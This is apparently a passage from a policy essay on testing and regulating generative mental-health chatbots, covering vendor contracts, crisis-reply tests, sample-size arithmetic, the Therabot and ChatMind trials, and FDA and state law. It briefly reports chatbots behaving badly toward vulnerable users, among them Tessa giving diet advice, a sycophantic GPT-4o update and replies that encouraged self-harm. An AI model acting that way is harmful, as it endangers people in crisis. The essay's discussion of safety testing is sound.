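Suppose a bereavement charity with five staff offers a vendor's generative chatbot on its website. The periods below are only suggestions, but its contract should require the vendor to:

- list the exact model version, instructions, filters, memory settings and other components in use;
- give 30 days' written notice of any change to them, and pass on a model maker's retirement notice within two working days;
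- provide a private copy of the new version for testing, with the same settings that users will get;
- wait for the charity's written approval, and never treat silence as consent;
- keep the old version ready for 30 days after an update, where the model maker allows it;
- record which version produced each conversation;
- help users download their conversations and find other support if the service ends.

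The vendor also needs an emergency exception that lets it switch off a dangerous feature immediately, provided it tells the charity the same day. It should not be able to use the exception to add anything. If a large vendor won't let a small charity approve updates, the charity should at least insist on notice of them and the right to switch off the chatbot without penalty.

The charity can then repeat the same tests before each update, and compare the results with those it saved from the current version.

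| Test, with each script run five times | Replies | What should stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ten plain statements of suicidal intent | 50 | One reply that encourages self-harm, gives dangerous information or offers no help |
| Eight ten-message conversations in which grief turns into hopelessness | 400 | One dangerous reply, or at least three more missed warning signs than before |
| Ten ordinary messages about grief | 50 | At least five more cold or irrelevant replies than before |

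Pasting in 500 messages by hand would take nearly three hours at 20 seconds each. If the replies averaged 100 words, reading them would take about four more hours. Two staff could do the work in a day, ideally with a clinician to check doubtful replies. They should also test the helpline numbers and find out what happens when a user in crisis reaches a message limit. The charity should keep its scripts private so that the vendor can't tune the chatbot to pass them.

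If the current version gives a dangerous reply too, the charity should also take it offline. Passing the tests doesn't prove that an update is safe, because a rare failure may not show up in so few replies, but the tests would catch the kind of obvious fault that Tessa had.

### Old versions keep old faults

Staying on one version of a model also preserves its faults. A charity that stayed on GPT-4o might have kept a model that missed a child's early signs of self-harm. A charity that refused the October 2025 update to GPT-5 would have kept a version that handled delusions badly.

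This is a good argument against freezing a chatbot indefinitely, but a charity can keep the current version just long enough to test the next one. If the tests take a day, it can approve a good update within a week, and the emergency exception lets the vendor act on the worst faults sooner. Users keep talking to the older version during that week, but the delay is usually worth accepting because a newer version may detect crises better and still give worse advice.

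A bigger risk is that a busy charity may approve one version and forget about it for years. To prevent this, approval could expire after six months unless staff have tested the current version against the newest one and written down why they are keeping it. A charity that can't spare two days a year for this probably shouldn't offer the chatbot.

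## What clinical-style validation would require

A charity can find out in a day that an update is dangerous, but finding out whether the chatbot helps anyone takes longer. Makers of medical treatments have to answer the same question, and they test in stages, giving the treatment to more people only as the evidence improves. None of the withdrawn chatbots completed every stage, although Tessa and Woebot had been through randomised trials. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA has not yet authorised a generative AI device for any medical use.

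### From intended use to monitoring

Suppose a company wants to offer a generative chatbot to adults with mild depression. It would need to:

1. State the intended use. The company names the condition, the users and anyone it excludes, such as under-18s and people who are suicidal.
2. Analyse the hazards. Staff list what could go wrong, how serious and how likely each problem is, and what would prevent it.
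3. Write test scenarios. Clinicians turn each hazard into conversations and decide beforehand which replies would fail.
4. Run a supervised pilot with a few dozen people.
5. Run a randomised trial. The comparison should be something users might realistically do instead.
6. Record adverse events, including those among people who stop using the chatbot.
7. Monitor the chatbot after release. The company looks for harms too rare to show up in the trial, and for changes in how the chatbot behaves.

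Formally excluding people from using a chatbot doesn't stop them from using it, as Slingshot found with Ash, so the hazard analysis has to cover them too. At a November 2025 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisers, an agency official recommended ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) lists missed crises, misread symptoms and poor therapeutic content among the hazards she named.

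For Tessa, one entry might have described a user with an eating disorder who asks how to lose weight. The harm could be serious, and NEDA's screening data suggested that such users would be common. The safeguard could have been a fixed reply that declined to give diet advice, and Alexis Conason's questions would have tested it. Anyone who checked that entry before Cass's upgrade would have seen that a generative feature could bypass the fixed reply.

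### How many risky conversations a test needs

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share *p* of conversations with people at risk. The chance that it gets through *n* independent conversations without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large

To show that a chatbot fails less than once in 1,000 at-risk conversations, a company needs about 3,000 such conversations without a failure. If the chatbot fails once, the company needs about 4,700, and if it fails twice, about 6,300.

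| At-risk conversations, all handled correctly | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 9, the number of times Tessa's crisis module was triggered in its pilot | 28% |
| 76, the number of flagged sessions in a study of Ash | 3.9% |
| 200, the number VERA-MH recommends | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row is generous to Tessa, whose crisis module raised at least one false alarm.

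Ordinary conversations are an inefficient way to collect these cases. About 1% of the conversations in Slingshot's random sample involved suicide or self-injury. At that rate, a company would need 300,000 ordinary conversations to find 3,000 risky ones. If it tested only 3,000 ordinary conversations, about 30 would be risky. The chatbot could fail in three of those 30, or 10%, and still score 99.9% overall.

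Testers therefore have to oversample at-risk users, usually by simulating them. But 3,000 conversations built from 100 profiles are not fully independent, because a chatbot that misunderstands one profile will probably misunderstand it every time. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the company needs 3,750 conversations with no detected failure, rather than 3,000, to support the same claim. The result also applies only to people who resemble the simulated users, so the company still needs a pilot with real users.

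### The versions of Therabot that failed

Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, went through most of these steps. The researchers began work in 2019 and trained the first version on conversations from online peer support groups, hoping it would learn to be encouraging. But when they told it they felt depressed, it replied that it did not want to get out of bed and expressed suicidal thoughts, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025).

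The team trained the second version on transcripts of educational psychotherapy videos. It answered "Mm hmm, go on" and usually attributed the user's problems to a parent by the fifth message. The team abandoned this version too and wrote its own training conversations, which took three years and more than 100 people.

The first version's fault showed up in a single message and the second's in a short conversation. Both versions were trained on data that sounded suitable for a therapist, so a company could have made either one look safe by describing only its training data.

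Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that over 90% of Therabot's replies followed good therapeutic practice in evaluations more than two years before the trial results came out, which gave the team the confidence to start the trial. Up to one reply in ten could still have fallen short, so this would have been a poor standard for public release, but it was more reasonable for a trial in which staff would read the conversations.

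### What the Therabot trial found

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports results for 210 American adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Only seven people dropped out.

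After eight weeks, depression scores on a scale of 0 to 27 had fallen by an average of 7.93 points in the Therabot group and 4.22 in the waiting-list group, according to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Dartmouth's announcement reported a 51% improvement among Therabot's users, but people on the waiting list improved by more than half as much without it, so the 3.7-point difference between the groups is a better estimate of what Therabot added.

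The trial also found a large difference in anxiety (*d* = 0.79) and a fairly large one in concern about weight (*d* = 0.63) at eight weeks. The weight-concern estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 1.18.

Participants knew whether they had Therabot, which may have influenced how they rated their symptoms. John Torous, the Boston psychiatrist, told The New York Times that the design could not show whether ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, would have worked as well. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, called the waiting list "reasonable enough" because most people with mental health conditions are not in treatment. That comparison tests whether Therabot is better than waiting, but many people now use a general-purpose assistant while they wait.

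### The people behind the chatbot

Staff read Therabot's messages throughout the trial. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. They probably read the messages after Therabot sent them, although The Star carried a report that a person reviewed every message first. National Elf Service describes staff checking replies afterwards and contacting participants to correct bad ones, and Jacobson told the FDA's advisers that his team monitored messages in "near real time".

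Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total. Staff corrected Therabot roughly once for every 2,100 messages it received, but those 13 corrections could have affected as many as one participant in eight. The number of corrections also doesn't show how well Therabot handled crises. Even if it had responded perfectly to 15 crises, its true failure rate in a crisis could still have been as high as 18%.

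The trial therefore tested Therabot together with its supervisors. Without them, some participants would have been left with the bad advice, and nobody knows what would have happened in the 15 cases that worried staff. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said when the results came out that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. In August 2026, Therabot was still available only in approved studies, according to Valley News (2026).

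### A fairer comparison

A Czech-led team has since run a small trial that partly answers Torous. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, a generative therapy chatbot (44 people), to ChatGPT (60) or to neither (43). The chatbot users were supposed to hold nine conversations over three weeks.

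Depression fell by 0.47 standard deviations more in people who used ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, than in people who used neither chatbot, and by 0.44 more in people who used ChatGPT. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. Neither clearly improved anxiety, wellbeing or scores on a second depression questionnaire.

The trial by Kuta and colleagues doesn't prove that ChatMind and ChatGPT are equally good, because it was designed to detect only a very large effect. In the ChatMind group, 39% of users completed every session, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. A company that charges for a specialised chatbot should have to show that it works better or is safer than the free assistant its customers already have.

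Limbic, the company whose chatbot has a Class II device approval, compared one of its generative products with digital workbooks in a trial its staff published as *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026). According to the company's summary of the earlier preprint, *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy* (2024), people used the product 2.4 times as often as the workbooks, but over six weeks it was only as safe and effective as they were. A trial that compared the product with a waiting list could not have shown that the extra use brought no extra improvement.

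Pooled results are also mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combined ten studies on depression, with 1,301 participants, and found a moderate benefit (*d* = −0.40; negative means fewer symptoms). In eight studies on anxiety, with 1,161 participants, the difference was close to zero.

### Counting harm

Many trials have not looked for harm systematically, so researchers can't take the absence of complaints in them as evidence of safety. *AI and Mental Health Care*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a systematic review in which only two of many trials explicitly monitored adverse events, though it notes that newer studies have begun to do so.

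Kuta and colleagues reported no adverse events, but only 104 participants used a chatbot, so serious harm could still affect nearly 3% of similar users. They also excluded anyone receiving psychiatric treatment, to reduce the risk of distress. The trial therefore can't show how either chatbot affects those patients.

The FDA's advisers wanted companies to monitor chatbots after release for declining performance, signs of overuse and drift beyond their intended use, and to give patients and clinicians a way to report harm. These reports are easier to interpret if the company records how many people used the chatbot and which version they had. For example, 12 reports of worsening depression among 500 users should worry a company much more than 12 among 500,000, if both groups were equally likely to report it.

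### Federal law in late 2026

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines a digital mental health device as one intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. At the start of the committee's meeting on 6 November 2025, the chair said that members would not discuss general-purpose generative AI.

The FDA asked them about an imaginary prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who were not in therapy. They wanted trials to:

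- compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list;
- exclude as few people as possible;
- measure how well people function in daily life as well as their symptoms;
- report how often the chatbot missed a safety problem;
- begin under clinicians' oversight and reduce it step by step.

They considered a chatbot sold without a prescription much riskier. For people with an existing diagnosis, they would consider one only in mild cases, and only with evidence as strong as they would require for supervised use. They were deeply uncomfortable with unsupervised use by anyone aged 21 or under.

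This advice was not binding. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its policy on wellness products with *General Wellness* (2026). The new policy kept the main exemption, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The FDA does not intend to regulate a product as a device if its maker intends it solely for general wellness and it poses a low risk. Helping people relax or manage stress can count as general wellness, but treating depression does not.

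Slingshot argued at the November meeting that Ash could remain in this category. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, said at the same meeting that the distinction was flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Slingshot's own audit supports her point about users.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA's paper ranks risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The device's maker would be responsible for evaluating the finished product, even when another company supplies the underlying model. Model makers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about their models. The FDA's paper does not explain which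 chatbots count as devices or how much evidence each level of risk requires.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no policy. Reuter (2026) reported in November, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, that the agency had received hundreds of comments. Covington thinks formal guidance could be months or years away. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a document on clinical evidence for digital mental health treatments, which MedTech Dive described as still "under construction".

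The FDA is trying another approach, a pilot programme called TEMPO. Participating companies may ask FDA not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data from real patients. Limbic is taking part with an AI voice service that provides therapy in 20-minute phone calls. A clinician oversees the service, which is for people with clinically significant depression or anxiety who have Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for older Americans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. TEMPO gives patients access sooner, but data collected without a comparison group can't show how many of them would have recovered anyway.

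### State laws

States have moved faster, but in different directions. On 4 August 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. The law also covers advertising (DLA Piper, 2025). According to Newsday, Nevada has also banned AI treatment, while Utah allows therapy chatbots that protect health information and disclose that they aren't human.

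Other states followed in 2026. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* describes Maine's ban on AI therapy without a licensed professional and a similar Rhode Island law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Tennessee targets AI systems that pose as qualified mental health professionals. Vermont requires a licensed professional to review AI mental health advice before a patient sees it.

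*U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026) points out that a chatbot that is legal in one state could expose its maker to criminal penalties in another. Illinois bans offering a chatbot to the public as therapy with no licensed professional involved, even if the maker can prove that it works. If Dartmouth offered Therabot there in this way, it would face the same ban as an untested app.

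California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a protocol for mental health crises, and protect minors, for example by blocking sexual content and enforcing breaks. It does not require a clinical trial.

### Which of the withdrawn products the rules would cover

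Most of these rules came after the failures. The table gives estimates of how they would apply to the same products today. Courts and regulators have not decided most of these questions.

| Product | Federal device rules | Illinois ban | California's companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | Probably, because it was meant to prevent an illness | Unclear for a prevention course | Probably not |
| Chai and Replika | Probably not | Only if offered as therapy | Yes |
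| Character.AI | Probably not | Possibly, because of its "therapist" characters | Yes |
| ChatGPT with the April 2025 update | No | Probably not | Unclear |
| Koko's GPT-3 trial | Probably not | Unclear | Probably not |
| Woebot | Yes, if offered as treatment | Probably | Unclear |
| Yara AI | Possibly, as a "therapy platform" | Probably | Unclear |
| Ash | Disputed | Probably, and Slingshot withdrew it there | Unclear |

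Device rules would have helped most with Tessa, because its maker would have had to justify adding generated replies as a major change. California's law addresses the crisis failures alleged against Chai and Character.AI, and children's access to sexual content on Replika, but it would not clearly have required Luka to explain its update to adults. The Illinois ban applies most clearly to Woebot, Yara and Ash, whose makers withdrew them voluntarily.

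None of the three would clearly have stopped the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which had far more users than any of the therapy apps.

### When the model changes before the results arrive

By the time Kuta and colleagues published their results in April 2026, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, the model most of their ChatGPT group had used. Therabot took about six years to get from its first version to published results. Heinz doubts that the FDA will ever approve it, because the agency is used to drugs and apps that stay the same.

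Dartmouth avoids part of this problem by running Therabot on its own servers. Developers also don't need a new trial for every update. A trial can establish that a certain kind of treatment works. Developers can then use regression tests and an agreed change plan to check whether a new version still delivers it safely. Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, told the FDA's advisers that any new therapeutic strategy that emerges should have a separate trial.

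Jacobson proposed that developers test their chatbots continuously while the FDA audits their methods. Zuckerman thought it nearly impossible to evaluate products that change constantly, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Audits would require fewer government staff, but the agency would need access to the failed conversations as well as the company's scores. It would also need the power to order a new trial when an update changes what the chatbot does.

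### Harms too rare for a trial

If serious harm affected one in 1,000 people on a waiting list and two in 1,000 chatbot users, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Therabot's trial had about 100 in each. A trial of that size can therefore miss a doubling of the risk, which would mean 1,000 more people seriously harmed per million users.

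Drug trials have the same limitation, which is why drug makers monitor safety after approval. Chatbot developers can partly make up for it before release by testing many at-risk cases, which lets them see how the chatbot responds to rare situations without waiting for them to occur. To learn how many users come to harm, they have to monitor the chatbot after release.

The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for better monitoring afterwards. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned the advisers that the agency too often approves products first and looks for problems later. The trade makes sense for harms that no affordable trial could find, but it would not justify releasing a chatbot that gives diet plans to people with eating disorders, because a clinician can find that problem in fifteen minutes.

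### Assistants that claim no medical purpose

As in Britain, the maker of a general-purpose assistant can avoid medical device rules by claiming no medical purpose. Yet in Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT reduced depression about as much as the therapy chatbot did.

Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, asked the FDA to regulate companion chatbots as medical devices. Applying full device rules to every general-purpose assistant would go too far, because a company could then need a clinical trial before updating a tool that people mostly use for emails and homework. But a company can know that many of its users are in crisis even if it doesn't claim a medical purpose, as OpenAI's own estimates show.

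A better rule would base the evidence required on both what a company claims about its chatbot and how people are known to use it. Any chatbot with many users in distress would need a hazard analysis, tests with many at-risk cases and monitoring for harm. Only a company that claimed its chatbot treated depression would also need a randomised trial. California's law partly does this by imposing crisis duties on companion chatbots regardless of what their makers claim about health, but it is less clear whether the law covers general-purpose assistants.

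### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people. Jacobson says there are about 1,600 Americans with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Valley News reports that nearly half of psychologists in a 2025 American Psychological Association survey had no openings for new patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber represents companies that would sell these tools, but the provider shortage supports its concern.

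Suppose 100,000 people would use a chatbot next year. If it helped an extra 10% of them recover, delaying its release by a year would mean 10,000 fewer recoveries. If it also seriously harmed one in 1,000, releasing it would harm 100 people. Many would accept that trade, but if the true benefit were zero, releasing it would still harm 100 people. Only a trial can show which case is closer to the truth, so the shortage of therapists is more a reason to fund trials quickly than to skip them.

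People could also get access before the evidence is complete if staff supervised the conversations, as they did in Therabot's trial. If 100,000 people used a chatbot as much as the trial's participants did, they would send about 26 million messages in eight weeks. At ten seconds for each message and its reply, reading them all would take about 225 full-time reviewers. Staff would also have to handle roughly 250 safety concerns a day, many of them at night. That would be expensive, but weekly sessions for the same 100,000 people would take 4,000 therapists if each can see 25 patients a week.
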